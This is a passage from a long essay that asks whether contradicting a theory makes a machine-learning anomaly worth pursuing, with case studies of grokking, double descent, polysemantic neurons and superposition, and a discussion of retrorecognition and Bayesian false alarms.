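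Even researchers who think the U-curve can be recovered with a better measure of model complexity disagree about which measure to use. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) proposes effective dimensionality, which counts the directions in weight space that the data determine, and reports that it tracks test performance in both linear and deep models once training loss is near zero. Wilson relies on the same measure. Curth and colleagues object that in linear regression, effective dimensionality does not fall once parameters outnumber examples, so it cannot explain the second descent there.

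Error may therefore still be U-shaped in complexity, for some definition of complexity that people chose after seeing the results. But the rule that students learned and could apply, that larger models do worse past a certain size, was false.

### Half of a multiplication table

It is harder to identify a particular belief that grokking contradicts. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where a divided by b is the number c for which b × c and a leave the same remainder after division by 97. The table has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on a random half of them. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn any structure only from the equations.

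The network reached nearly perfect accuracy on the half of the table used for training in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only at around a million. The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. With more data, accuracy on the two parts of the table stayed closer together. In another task, with 25 to 30% of the table available for training, removing a further 1% raised the typical time to generalize by 40 to 50%. On some of the harder operations, the network never generalized.

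Grokking plainly conflicts with early stopping, the practice of ending training when performance on held-back examples stops improving. In the division experiment, the loss on those examples rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, so an engineer who followed the rule would have stopped near the beginning with a useless network. Jeffares and colleagues describe grokking as contradicting the practice. But early stopping is advice about when further training is likely to be worthwhile, and it doesn't imply that later improvement is impossible. Nakkiran and colleagues had also weakened the case for early stopping two years before the grokking result, when they found that longer training can undo overfitting and that stopping early helps only in a fairly narrow range of model sizes.

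A vaguer candidate is the expectation that test performance follows training performance with a modest lag. Power and colleagues write that practitioners were used to small improvements in accuracy after the loss on held-out examples stopped falling. Late improvement was therefore familiar, though not after such a long delay. Nobody had stated how long the lag could be, so the expectation didn't rule out any particular delay.

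Formal generalization theory is the weakest candidate for a theory that grokking contradicted. Generalization bounds don't specify when in training the gap between training and test performance should shrink, so they are compatible with both a large gap at step 1,000 and a tiny one at step 1,000,000. Wilson leaves grokking out of his argument because researchers do not typically treat it as inconsistent with generalization theory, and his opponents have offered little argument against him on this point.

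### Learning after the training score is perfect

In 2018, four years before grokking had a name, Soudry and colleagues proved a theorem implying that useful learning can continue after a network classifies its whole training set correctly. The theorem applies to linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate. Gradient descent on the usual classification loss, with no weight decay, keeps turning the boundary towards the position that maximizes the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example.

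The loss never reaches zero. Even when every example is on the correct side of the boundary, the loss falls a little further if the weights grow, and the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient. In the simplest version, with one weight w and a loss of e⁻ʷ, the weight grows at a rate of e⁻ʷ and is roughly ln t after t steps, or about 6.9 after 1,000 steps and 13.8 after a million. The error in the boundary's direction shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t. Test accuracy can rise during this period even while the loss on held-back examples gets worse, because the growing weights make the remaining mistakes more confident.

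Anyone who knew this result had no reason to think learning stops when training accuracy reaches 100%. But the result describes gradual improvement in linear models, and nobody could have used it to derive a long plateau followed by a steep rise.

A simple model that does show the whole sequence is ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that it can fit its training data early, generalize badly for as long as one likes and then generalize well. When parameters outnumber examples, the data fix the weights in some directions and leave them free in others. If the correct weights are all zero, the simplest case they treat, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in a given direction by

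1 − η(κ + λ),

where η is the step size, λ is the weight decay and κ is the curvature of the training loss in that direction.

With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a weight decay λ of 0.001, each step multiplies the error by 0.8999 in a direction that the training data determine, where the curvature is 1. The error shrinks a hundredfold in about 44 steps. In a free direction, the curvature is 0 and only weight decay acts, so the factor is 0.9999 and the same reduction takes about 46,000 steps. The training loss doesn't depend on the free directions, so it is tiny almost from the start. But new examples vary along those directions, so the random initial weights there distort predictions until weight decay removes them.

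When the weight decay is small, the time to generalize is inversely proportional to it, so a model with a tenth of the weight decay takes roughly ten times as long to generalize. For one of the paper's standard settings (100 examples, 1,000 features, a step size of 1 and weight decay of 0.0001), the formula implies that test loss stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000 steps. Experiments with linear models agreed well with the formulas, and small neural networks showed similar trends.

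Unlike the countable hypothesis bound, this derivation lets someone who knows the settings forecast the delay before training begins. The mathematics is old enough that a statistician could have made the forecast decades ago if asked. In earlier experiments, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, had already found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, and induced it on arithmetic tasks by adding input dimensions that contained spurious information.

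The proof has an important gap, because it requires weight decay. Power and colleagues had turned weight decay off in the run that made grokking famous, to show how late generalization can begin. The ridge regression proof therefore establishes one sufficient cause of grokking, but the most famous example must have had another. Power and colleagues did use weight decay in most of their other experiments, where it more than halved the data the network needed compared with most alternatives. Xu and colleagues also assume that the training labels contain no errors, and they have not been able to extend the proof to noisy labels.

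### Several mechanisms behind one curve

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo a prime to see what happens inside a network during the plateau. They found that the trained network represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation, like adding hours on a clock face. Power and colleagues had already seen circles in pictures of their networks' weights. Nanda's team measured how much of the network's output came from the rotation method throughout training, and found that this share grew steadily while test accuracy was still poor. Test accuracy jumped only later, as weight decay removed the memorized answers.

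That analysis makes grokking somewhat less mysterious. Grokking looks sudden partly because it is measured by accuracy, which hardly changes until the general method outweighs the memorized one. The analysis is strong evidence, but only about one small network and one kind of arithmetic.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, derived delay laws for a case that doesn't require weight decay. In their setup, one input feature determines the label but has a small amplitude ε, and many others are noise. The model first quickly fits the training labels using the noise features. The useful feature's contribution grows along an S-shaped curve on a time scale of about 1/(εq), where q is the share of the variation in the labels that the noise features cannot fit. A useful feature with half the amplitude therefore takes about twice as long to learn.

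In this model, weight decay can prevent grokking. The contribution of the useful feature, ideally 1, settles at 1 − λ/(εq), or at zero if that is negative, where λ is the weight decay and ε is the amplitude. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, q is about 0.1. If the weight decay is 0.001 and the amplitude is 0.01, the contribution settles at about zero, and in their simulation the model never reached 95% test accuracy. If the amplitude is 0.1 instead, the contribution settles at about 0.9. But in ridge regression with small weight decay, slightly more weight decay shortens the delay before grokking. Gning and Dohmatob warn that different causes can produce very similar learning curves.

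Researchers still disagree about how the size of the weights affects grokking. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, plotted loss against the overall size of the weights and found that the curve is typically L-shaped for training loss and U-shaped for test loss. A network that starts with very large weights can fit its training data while its test loss is still high, and it generalizes only once the weights have shrunk. They used this explanation to induce grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in arithmetic. But Jeffares and colleagues point to an experiment by another team in which the weights grew during grokking.

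Jeffares and colleagues repeated both kinds of experiment. In both, as test error improved, the effective number of parameters on test inputs diverged from the number on training inputs, as in double descent. This is a correlation, so the divergence may be a sign of generalization without being its cause. In the image task, they also replaced the unusually large initial weights with ordinary ones. The network then took about 100 steps instead of 100,000 to find a solution that generalized, and grokking did not occur.

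Xu and colleagues list a dozen or so other proposed explanations, including instabilities in the training algorithm, competition between a memorizing and a generalizing part of the network, and a late shift from nearly linear to more flexible learning. Many may be correct for the networks in which people tested them. It is less clear that grokking is a single phenomenon, and a law describing the delay under one mechanism cannot show what caused the delay in another network.

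### How strong were the beliefs that failed?

No theorem or quantitative model failed in any of these cases. The strongest belief to fail was the textbook account of model size, which double descent contradicted. That account was a working assumption, but a firm one, since statisticians based model-selection methods on it and it predicted which way test error would move. Double descent is an anomaly for both this assumption and the formal theory that Wilson defends, but it refutes only the assumption, so the two sides are largely arguing about different theories.

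The random-label experiments contradicted another working assumption, that measures of capacity explain why networks generalize. Grokking contradicted the least: only a rule of thumb and an expectation that set no time limit. It remains an anomaly that refutes no theory, and a strict version of the criterion would have given it low priority. Researchers pursued it anyway, and within about four years they had proved how it can arise in one of the oldest models in statistics.

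## Did contradiction show where to look? Polysemantic neurons and superposition

One reason to pursue a contradiction is that it points to a false belief, which should make the explanation easier to find. Polysemantic neurons are a good test of this claim because they respond to several unrelated features, which conflicts with the working assumption that each neuron stands for one feature.

Anyone can observe polysemantic neurons by checking which inputs activate a neuron. Superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons, would explain them. Researchers sometimes use the two terms interchangeably, but the observation would stand even if the hypothesis were false.

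### One neuron, one feature

The assumption came from neuroscience. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) connects it to the neuron doctrine, which holds that individual neurons are the structural and functional units of the nervous system. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, and neurons were the obvious parts to start with.

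One popular technique started from an image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to make a chosen neuron respond more strongly. The resulting picture is easy to interpret only if the neuron detects one kind of thing. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, criticised existing techniques for assuming that each neuron does. They were mainly thinking of different views of the same thing, such as the rows of produce and the storefront that a neuron identifying grocery stores has to respond to. Their method sorted the images that most activated a neuron into groups and made a separate picture for each group.

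Some hidden neurons in the later layers of an image network gave stranger results. One responded to turtles and scuba divers, but also to sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. Even when the image-generating process started from an average image of faces or cars, it produced something like a turtle wearing goggles. Nguyen and colleagues thought the neuron might represent an abstract concept such as "something underwater", respond to round outlines, or be part of a representation spread over many neurons. They tried two methods of finding the pixels that activated it, but neither settled the question. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) reported similar blends of objects in another network, trained to recognise 205 kinds of places.

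Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues relied more heavily on the assumption in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). They built "semantic dictionaries", which pair each neuron's activity with a picture of what the neuron detects, and acknowledged that these require a neuron's meaning to stay fairly consistent across images. They also reported many neurons without a clean meaning, including some that responded to a mixture such as cats and cars.

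The problem became more serious when researchers tried to read algorithms from the weights between neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced how a network recognized cars by combining features for wheels and windows. But one neuron in that network responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Pictures of what activated it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny metal, so it was not detecting a subtle property shared by cats and cars. If a neuron that responds to five features connects to another that responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features, and nobody can interpret them separately.

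Not all researchers held the assumption firmly. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that individual neurons in image networks were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Olah and colleagues describe researchers as divided over whether neurons have understandable meanings at all, and they already allowed a feature to correspond to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. Polysemantic neurons therefore refuted a premise that particular methods needed but that only some researchers believed was true of networks in general.

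### Two ways for the assumption to fail

If each neuron represents one feature and each feature has its own neuron, then the network can't have more features than neurons, and the features must align with individual neurons. A polysemantic neuron shows that at least one of these claims is wrong but not which one, which is Duhem's problem again.

Suppose a network represents two features with values f₁ and f₂, using two neurons whose activities are

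(f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2.

Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the features don't outnumber the neurons. Adding the two activities and dividing by √2 recovers f₁, and subtracting them and dividing by √2 recovers f₂. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note that every neuron can help represent every input even when the network has no more features than dimensions.

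The two failures need different remedies. If the features merely fail to line up with the neurons, researchers can look for a rotation that separates them. If there are more features than neurons, no rotation can give each feature its own neuron. A third possibility is that a neuron represents one concept that researchers have not recognised, as in the "something underwater" explanation.

### Five features in two dimensions

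When Elhage and colleagues began their work, they knew of no clear demonstration that networks could represent features in superposition. Nobody can list the true features of a real network, so they used artificial data whose features they chose. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is 0 with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. When S is close to 1, the features are sparse, meaning they are rarely active. Many real features seem to be sparse. For example, most positions in a photograph do not contain a dog's head.

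The network compresses the n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature in the compressed space. The list b contains a constant offset, or bias, for each feature. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

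Without the ReLU, such a network does best by storing only the m most important features. An additional feature would have to overlap with the others, and the resulting errors would cancel or outweigh the benefit of storing it.

With the ReLU, the outcome depends on sparsity. In one experiment, the team gave the network five features of different importance and only two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles. At 80% sparsity, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

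The benefit of the pentagon can be checked by hand. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. For directions of length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. Suppose the first feature has the value 1 and the others are 0. With no bias, the reconstruction before the ReLU is

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31).

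The squared errors add up to 1.5. The ReLU turns both negative numbers into 0, which is the correct answer for those features, and the total error falls to 0.19. A network that stores only two of the five features makes an error of 1 whenever a dropped feature is active. If all five are equally likely to be active, its average error is 0.6. The pentagon is therefore better than storing two features if there is a ReLU, but much worse if there isn't.

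A negative bias can reduce the remaining overlap of 0.31. With a bias of −0.45 and directions 20% longer, the network would reconstruct a feature value of 1 perfectly, but a value of 0.5 as about 0.28. The trained networks in the team's pentagon experiments used only a slight negative bias.

This arithmetic assumes that one feature is active at a time. If all five have the value 1, their directions cancel, h is zero, and the network recovers nothing. Sparse features are rarely active together. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, two or more are active together in only about 2% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time. With sparse features, the network can represent three extra features, but it occasionally makes large errors.

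The overlaps in the pentagon are large because it has only two dimensions. The number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a network with a high-dimensional space could in principle represent many more features with less interference.

The pentagon doesn't fully explain polysemantic neurons, because its compressed layer has no activation function and nothing favors aligning features with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 hidden neurons, each followed by a ReLU. When features were often active, each neuron handled one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, until all of them were. The network also did useful computation with overlapping features instead of only storing them.

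Researchers at Redwood Research and DeepMind replicated the main compression results, so there is little doubt that superposition occurs in toy networks. The evidence from real networks is less direct. In one image network, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, which fits the model if complex features such as floppy ears are rarer than simple edges. But this pattern was already known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The team warned that the geometric patterns in particular might occur only in the toy model.

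In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful. Researchers still use the toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies a version in which all features are equally important, and distinguishes networks that represent every feature from networks that superpose some features and drop others.

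### Searching for more directions than neurons

If networks use superposition, researchers need to look for more directions than there are neurons. Sparse dictionary learning can do this, whereas older methods such as principal component analysis find at most one direction per dimension. The best-known form of sparse dictionary learning is the sparse autoencoder, which OpenAI used to find the toxic persona in GPT-4o.

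A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild a network's activity from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. If a is the activity at some layer, a common version chooses directions dₖ of length 1 and non-negative strengths zₖ, called latents, to minimise

‖a − Σ zₖdₖ‖² + λ Σ zₖ.

The squared term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The other term penalises large latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Researchers hope that each direction will then correspond to one feature.

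Several teams applied the method to language models in 2022 and 2023 (Sharkey, 2025, *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*). Many of the latents seemed to have a single meaning, even in layers where neurons did not. One neuron in a small language model that Anthropic studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. According to *what are polysemantic neurons*, Anthropic's Christopher Olah became very optimistic after these results and called superposition "now primarily an engineering problem".

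Readable latents do not prove the hypothesis, because a method that only grouped similar inputs could also produce directions that people find easy to name. The dictionaries also leave out information that the network uses. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activity in GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million latents, its language-modelling loss rose to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computation. Other researchers could predict much of the size and direction of such reconstruction errors from the original activity, so the errors are not purely random.

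The method produced anomalies of its own. One was shrinkage, in which the penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse also makes it underestimate the strength of every feature it uses. This follows from the formula. If a single direction with true strength s explains the activity, the autoencoder minimises (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2. With a strength of 1 and λ of 0.2, the latent is 0.9. Researchers quickly responded with several modified methods.

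Other anomalies raise doubts about what the dictionary is finding:

- In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a general latent with more specific ones. A latent for cats may become separate latents for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats, so it is unclear which dictionary has the right list of features. Researchers disagree about whether this is a problem.
- In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general one's job. The word "elephant" should activate both a latent for elephants and a latent for words that begin with "e". The autoencoder can save on the penalty by letting the elephant latent carry both pieces of information. The other latent then responds to words beginning with "e", except "elephant".
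- Some features seem to need several dimensions. Language models can represent the months of the year as points around a circle, which a list of separate directions breaks into pieces. The list also doesn't explain why the months form a circle.

The results on practical tasks were mixed. In one test of grammatical judgment, a single latent was more accurate than the dataset's official labels. More often, no small group of latents matched the concept researchers wanted. For example, autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text had them.

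Absorption contradicts the method's assumption that sparser descriptions are easier to interpret, and the circle of months contradicts its assumption that each feature is a single direction. The disappointing practical results contradict no comparable theory. Yet in Sharkey's account, a 2025 paper by Smith and colleagues on practical tasks did the most to change opinion. The practical results seem to have affected researchers' confidence at least as much as the contradictions did.

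### Sharkey's second crisis

Sharkey divides the history of mechanistic interpretability into two waves, which he treats as small-scale versions of Kuhn's paradigms. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that networks contain interpretable structure, mostly by studying neurons. Polysemantic neurons threw that approach into crisis. A second wave then began with the toy model of superposition and with sparse dictionaries. By June 2025, Sharkey thought this wave was in crisis too, partly because nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature. He acknowledged that some researchers disagreed and that work with existing methods was still progressing.

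He proposed parameter decomposition as a possible way forward. It divides up the network's weights instead of its activity. If θ is the full list of weights, the aim is to find components such that

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

where each component implements one mechanism, or step, of what the network does. The components must add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any given input. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, researchers should be able to remove it without affecting the network's answers to questions that don't depend on that fact.

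In this approach, a feature is any property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. The approach's components must add up to a fixed set of weights, which limits how finely it can divide them, whereas a dictionary can keep growing and splitting its features. A mechanism can also involve several dimensions or layers, so months represented in a circle need not be an exception.

The pentagon is a convenient test because its mechanisms seem clear. Its matrix W has two rows and five columns, one column per feature. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the expected answer for toy models of this kind is a set of components, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. When only one feature is active, removing the other columns should barely change the output.

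In a comment on Sharkey's essay, Adam Shai doubted that this was a fundamental change. He replaced "parameter" with "activation" in a passage of Sharkey's argument and got an equally good case for "activation decomposition", roughly what the field was already doing. He also suspected that researchers who call features fundamental usually mean representations that affect what the network computes. If so, they were already thinking about mechanisms. He thought the field still lacked the right framework, and he cited as weak evidence how little progress it had made on systems that are so easy to experiment on.

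Sharkey replied that he had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, and that a method designed to fix the second wave's problems would naturally resemble the second wave. He did not think slow progress was a reason to search far from current ideas. Shai's substitution shows that redefining a feature is not enough to separate the two approaches, but it works less well against the requirement that the components add up to the weights, because a network has one set of weights but a different pattern of activity for every input.

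Sparse dictionaries were still in use in 2026, when Vetter and colleagues built on them to study emergent misalignment. Parameter decomposition has a weaker track record. Sharkey conceded in 2025 that the existing methods were not scalable or robust enough to show that they resolve the anomalies in practice. Success on a toy model is encouraging, but researchers already know the right answer for such a model.

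### What the contradiction contributed

Researchers could see from the contradiction which assumption to give up, namely that each neuron represents one feature. Because a single neuron could respond to both cats and cars, studying more neurons one at a time was unlikely to solve the problem. It made sense to study combinations of neurons instead, whether the network had more features than neurons or its features just weren't aligned with individual neurons. Researchers studying emergent misalignment had no comparable starting point.

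But this guidance came slowly. Nguyen and colleagues described polysemantic neurons in 2016, and teams only began applying sparse dictionaries to them in 2022 and 2023. Researchers explained the edge of stability much sooner, helped by a derivation whose premises they could test one at a time. The belief that each neuron represents one feature was only a working assumption, so when it failed, researchers had to invent an alternative.

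The contradiction also attracted little effort at first. Nguyen and colleagues treated the mixed neurons as a puzzle in a paper about making better pictures and left it to future research. The puzzle became urgent for Olah's group because their plan to read algorithms from weights would fail if neurons had many meanings. Someone choosing by usefulness would have picked it for the same reason, and someone choosing by reach could have picked it because researchers found polysemantic neurons in a wide range of networks. The case therefore doesn't favour contradiction over usefulness or reach as a way of choosing the anomaly, even if contradiction helped researchers explain it.

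A stronger objection is that neuroscientists already knew about such neurons. They call this mixed selectivity, and Sharkey traces observations of it to perhaps 1998. Geoffrey Hinton had suggested in 1981 that representations need not line up with individual neurons. In 1996, Olshausen and Field published work on sparse coding, the basis of sparse dictionary learning. A researcher who had asked a neuroscientist about the turtle neuron in 2016 might have learned that the assumption was doubtful and that a promising method already existed.

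That conversation might not have saved many years. Sharkey thinks more familiarity with neuroscience would have saved some time, but not a huge amount. Elhage and colleagues estimated that sparse coding for a large language model would mean breaking down a table of millions of neurons by billions of pieces of text. This would have taken a lot of computation even for researchers who knew the right method. Neuroscientists had also made limited progress with the same ideas, though they had the much harder job of recording from living brains.

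Whether the contradiction was real depends partly on whether mechanistic interpretability has an agreed framework. Many people think it doesn't have one yet and call the field pre-paradigmatic. Sharkey argues that it inherited one from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of minds as networks of simple units. He grants that the field may look pre-paradigmatic to someone who sees it as a branch of machine learning. Another commenter, TsviBT, asked what else to call a field that has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter.

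If neuroscience supplies the prevailing theory, polysemantic neurons were not an anomaly, because neuroscientists already expected them. If the field had no theory of its own, then under a strict definition they were a surprise but not an anomaly, because there was no theory to contradict. They count as a refuting anomaly only if the theory is the working assumption built into methods such as semantic dictionaries. Shai asked whether settling the paradigm question would change what a typical researcher should do, and Sharkey was not sure that it would. An answer would have made little difference to anyone trying to read a circuit in 2020, who still had to work out which of 25 possible connections a single weight represented.

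## Can the criterion be applied before the outcome is known?

When Nguyen and colleagues described their turtle neuron in 2016, nobody knew that such neurons would lead researchers to sparse dictionaries. The neuron could have been a quirk of one network or a flaw in the method used to make the pictures. A researcher who wants to choose anomalies by contradiction has to recognise the contradiction at that early stage and allow for the chance that the observation is a mistake.

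### Facts that became anomalies later

Lightman and Gingerich (1992) argued in *When Do Anomalies Begin?* that scientists recognise some anomalies only after a new theory has explained them, a pattern they called retrorecognition. Until then, people know the fact but ignore it or take it for granted.

One of their cases comes from Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, in which a planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, while the centre of that circle moves around the Earth. The planet looks brightest and appears to move backwards against the stars when it is at the point of the epicycle nearest the Earth. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn reach this point only when they are opposite the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy's geometry doesn't require this, so he had to assume that each planet went around its epicycle at exactly the right rate. In Copernicus's system the coincidence is unavoidable, because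 these planets appear to move backwards when the faster Earth overtakes them, and at that moment the Earth lies between the planet and the Sun. Astronomers used the coincidence in their tables for centuries, but nobody remarked that it was odd until Gemma Frisius, an astronomer of the generation after Copernicus.

The flatness problem in cosmology followed a similar course. In the Big Bang model, the fate of the universe depends on Ω, the ratio of its gravitational energy to the kinetic energy of its expansion. Unless Ω starts at exactly 1, it moves further from 1 as the universe expands. When Lightman and Gingerich wrote, cosmologists were confident that Ω was still between 0.1 and 10, so it must have started within about one part in 10⁵⁹ of 1, which the model allows but does not explain.

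Robert Dicke raised the problem in 1969, and for years few cosmologists took it seriously. Margaret Geller objected that there is only one universe, so it makes no sense to discuss how probable its starting conditions were. In 1981 Alan Guth proposed that the early universe briefly expanded extremely fast, which would have driven Ω close to 1 whatever its initial value. Many cosmologists then decided that the balance had needed explaining all along. Charles Misner said he had not thought the problem serious until Guth's model turned it into a standard piece of physics.

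Ptolemy's theory and the Big Bang model both permitted the odd fact without requiring it, so these anomalies were non-refuting. Such anomalies are usually easier to overlook than contradictions because no prediction fails. Lightman and Gingerich contrast their cases with Ernest Rutherford's discovery that alpha particles fired at atoms sometimes bounce back, which physicists soon saw as a serious problem for the model in which an atom's charge is spread thinly throughout its volume. Contradiction is a more practical criterion than its rivals in this respect, because a researcher can often see a failed prediction years before anyone can explain it.

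Another of their cases suggests that the criterion can be hard to apply in advance. Upland geese have webbed feet but rarely go near water, which is strange if a creator designed each species for its surroundings. Naturalists didn't treat such mismatches as anomalies until Darwin explained them by natural selection. People can miss a conflict when their theory is a loose belief from which nobody derives predictions, and many working assumptions in machine learning are equally loose.

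Five chosen cases show that retrorecognition happens, but not how often. Lightman and Gingerich concede that retrorecognition is hard to document because people seldom write about a problem they do not see.

### Mercury before Einstein

Laudan counts a problem as an anomaly for a theory only if a rival theory has already solved it, so anomalies can be identified only in hindsight. This condition has some merit, because before a rival succeeds, it may be impossible to tell whether an awkward fact means that the theory is wrong, that a calculation needs refining, or that an accident occurred that needs no explanation.

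Musgrave (1979), in *Problems with progress*, offered the orbit of Mercury as a counterexample. Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts slowly from one orbit to the next. In 1859 Le Verrier found that it shifts slightly faster than Newton's laws predict, and Einstein gave the first successful explanation of the excess in 1915, with general relativity. By Laudan's rule, the excess became an anomaly for Newton's theory only in 1915, although the planet's motion had not changed. Caamaño-Alegre agrees with Musgrave and extends his objection to non-refuting anomalies. In her view, an anomaly of either kind can give people reason to doubt a theory even if nobody has a better one.

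Musgrave's view is the one that suits decisions about pursuit, but the case of Mercury also shows the risk of relying on contradiction. Le Verrier used the method that had led to Neptune to predict an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades for this planet, which does not exist. They had an accurate measurement that conflicted with the most fundamental theory in physics, but almost no chance of explaining it with the ideas then available.

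According to Moser, Laudan gave an anomaly more weight if the gap between prediction and result was large, and if the theory had long failed to close it. Researchers can measure the gap as soon as they find the anomaly. Age doesn't help them judge a new anomaly, and it's ambiguous for an old one, because fifty years of failed attempts suggest both that the problem is deep and that the next attempt will fail.

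### Why famous successes cannot test the criterion

A list of discoveries is not a test of the criterion, because it leaves out the anomalies that led nowhere. This applies both to supporters' lists of discoveries that began with a contradiction and to opponents' lists of discoveries that did not.

A list of celebrated discoveries can show how often successes began with a contradiction, but a researcher needs to know how often contradictions lead to success, which can't be calculated without counting the failures. Suppose historians compile 20 celebrated discoveries in some field and find that 15 began with a contradiction and 5 with other surprises. If scientists in the field had pursued 300 contradictions and 50 other surprises, then only 5% of the contradictions succeeded, compared with 10% of the other surprises.

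Failures are rarely recorded. Caamaño-Alegre cites studies by Chinn and Brewer, who found that scientists and children respond to anomalous data in the same seven ways. They may ignore the data, reject them, exclude them from the theory's domain, set them aside for later, reinterpret them, make small changes to the theory, or replace it. Histories of great discoveries are unlikely to include any of these responses except the last.

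The well-known anomalies in machine learning were selected in the same way. Double descent, grokking, polysemantic neurons and the edge of stability are familiar because other researchers could reproduce them and found something to say about them. A strange result that turned out to come from mislabelled data would not appear beside them. Hindsight also affects how people classify the well-known anomalies, because once a result has overturned a belief, people may remember that belief as firmer than it was.

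Eventual success does not show that an early choice was sound, as Laudan pointed out about the first people to accept Copernicus's system. Luck affects whether any single choice succeeds, so only success rates over many choices can distinguish a good criterion from a bad one.

For a fair test, researchers would need to register anomalies before anyone had explained them. In each entry, they would name the theory that the anomaly contradicts, if any, and explain how. They would also estimate the probability that the effect is genuine and the probability that explaining it will change a theory, and define what would count as a change. People who did not know the outcomes would classify each anomaly. After a fixed number of years, someone would check every entry, including those that everybody had abandoned.

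Nobody appears to have applied the criterion before the outcome was known. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and methods before an experiment, but they propose it to make research more rigorous, not to test how people choose problems. Betley's team ran a survey before announcing emergent misalignment, but it concerned a single discovery that the team had already made.

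A register would contain outcomes only for the anomalies that someone pursued, so a laboratory would have to choose some projects at random to learn about the others. It would also need many entries. By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level), researchers would have to follow about 430 anomalies of each class to distinguish a success rate of 5% from one of 10%, or about 60 of each to distinguish 10% from 30%. A large conference could collect that many, but a single laboratory could not. The first useful results would probably concern false alarms, because researchers can find out whether an effect is genuine much sooner than whether it will change a theory.

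### Why a contradiction is more likely to be a false alarm

In one hypothetical anomaly, a laboratory trains a model whose test loss is far from the value predicted by a scaling law that has held in hundreds of earlier runs. In another, engineers fine-tune a model on legal contracts and it starts refusing questions about cooking, which no theory had predicted or ruled out. Either result could be genuine, or it could come from chance, a programming error or a misleading measurement.

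Hundreds of earlier runs followed the scaling law, so a real departure from it would mean that the law fails under conditions much like those in which it has always held. Before looking closely at the new result, the laboratory might therefore give it only a 5% chance of being real. Fine-tuned models often behave oddly, and there is no evidence against the refusals in particular, so the laboratory might give them a one-in-three chance of being real.

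Now suppose the evidence for each effect is equally good, in that it's five times as probable if the effect is real as it would be if the effect were not. Bayes' rule, in terms of odds, is

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence.

For the scaling anomaly, a probability of 0.05 means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 5 to 19, which is a probability of 5/24, or about 0.2, so the result is still probably false. For the fine-tuning anomaly, a probability of one third means odds of 1 to 2. Evidence of the same quality raises those odds to 5 to 2, a probability of about 0.7, so that result is probably true.

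The criterion is attractive mainly because the better people have tested a theory, the more they would learn from a genuine contradiction. But better testing also makes any apparent contradiction less likely to be genuine. This reduction in likelihood is small when the theory is a working assumption that few people ever tested. For example, the turtle neuron contradicted the assumption that each neuron has a single meaning, but this gave little reason to doubt the finding, because neurons had not always had a single meaning.

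Stronger evidence can remove the penalty. To reach a probability of 0.7, the scaling anomaly would need evidence of about 44 to 1. Three results at 5 to 1 would raise it to 0.87, because they multiply to 125 to 1 if they are independent. Training the same model again from different random starting weights guards against chance, but if the code contains an error, every run will repeat it.

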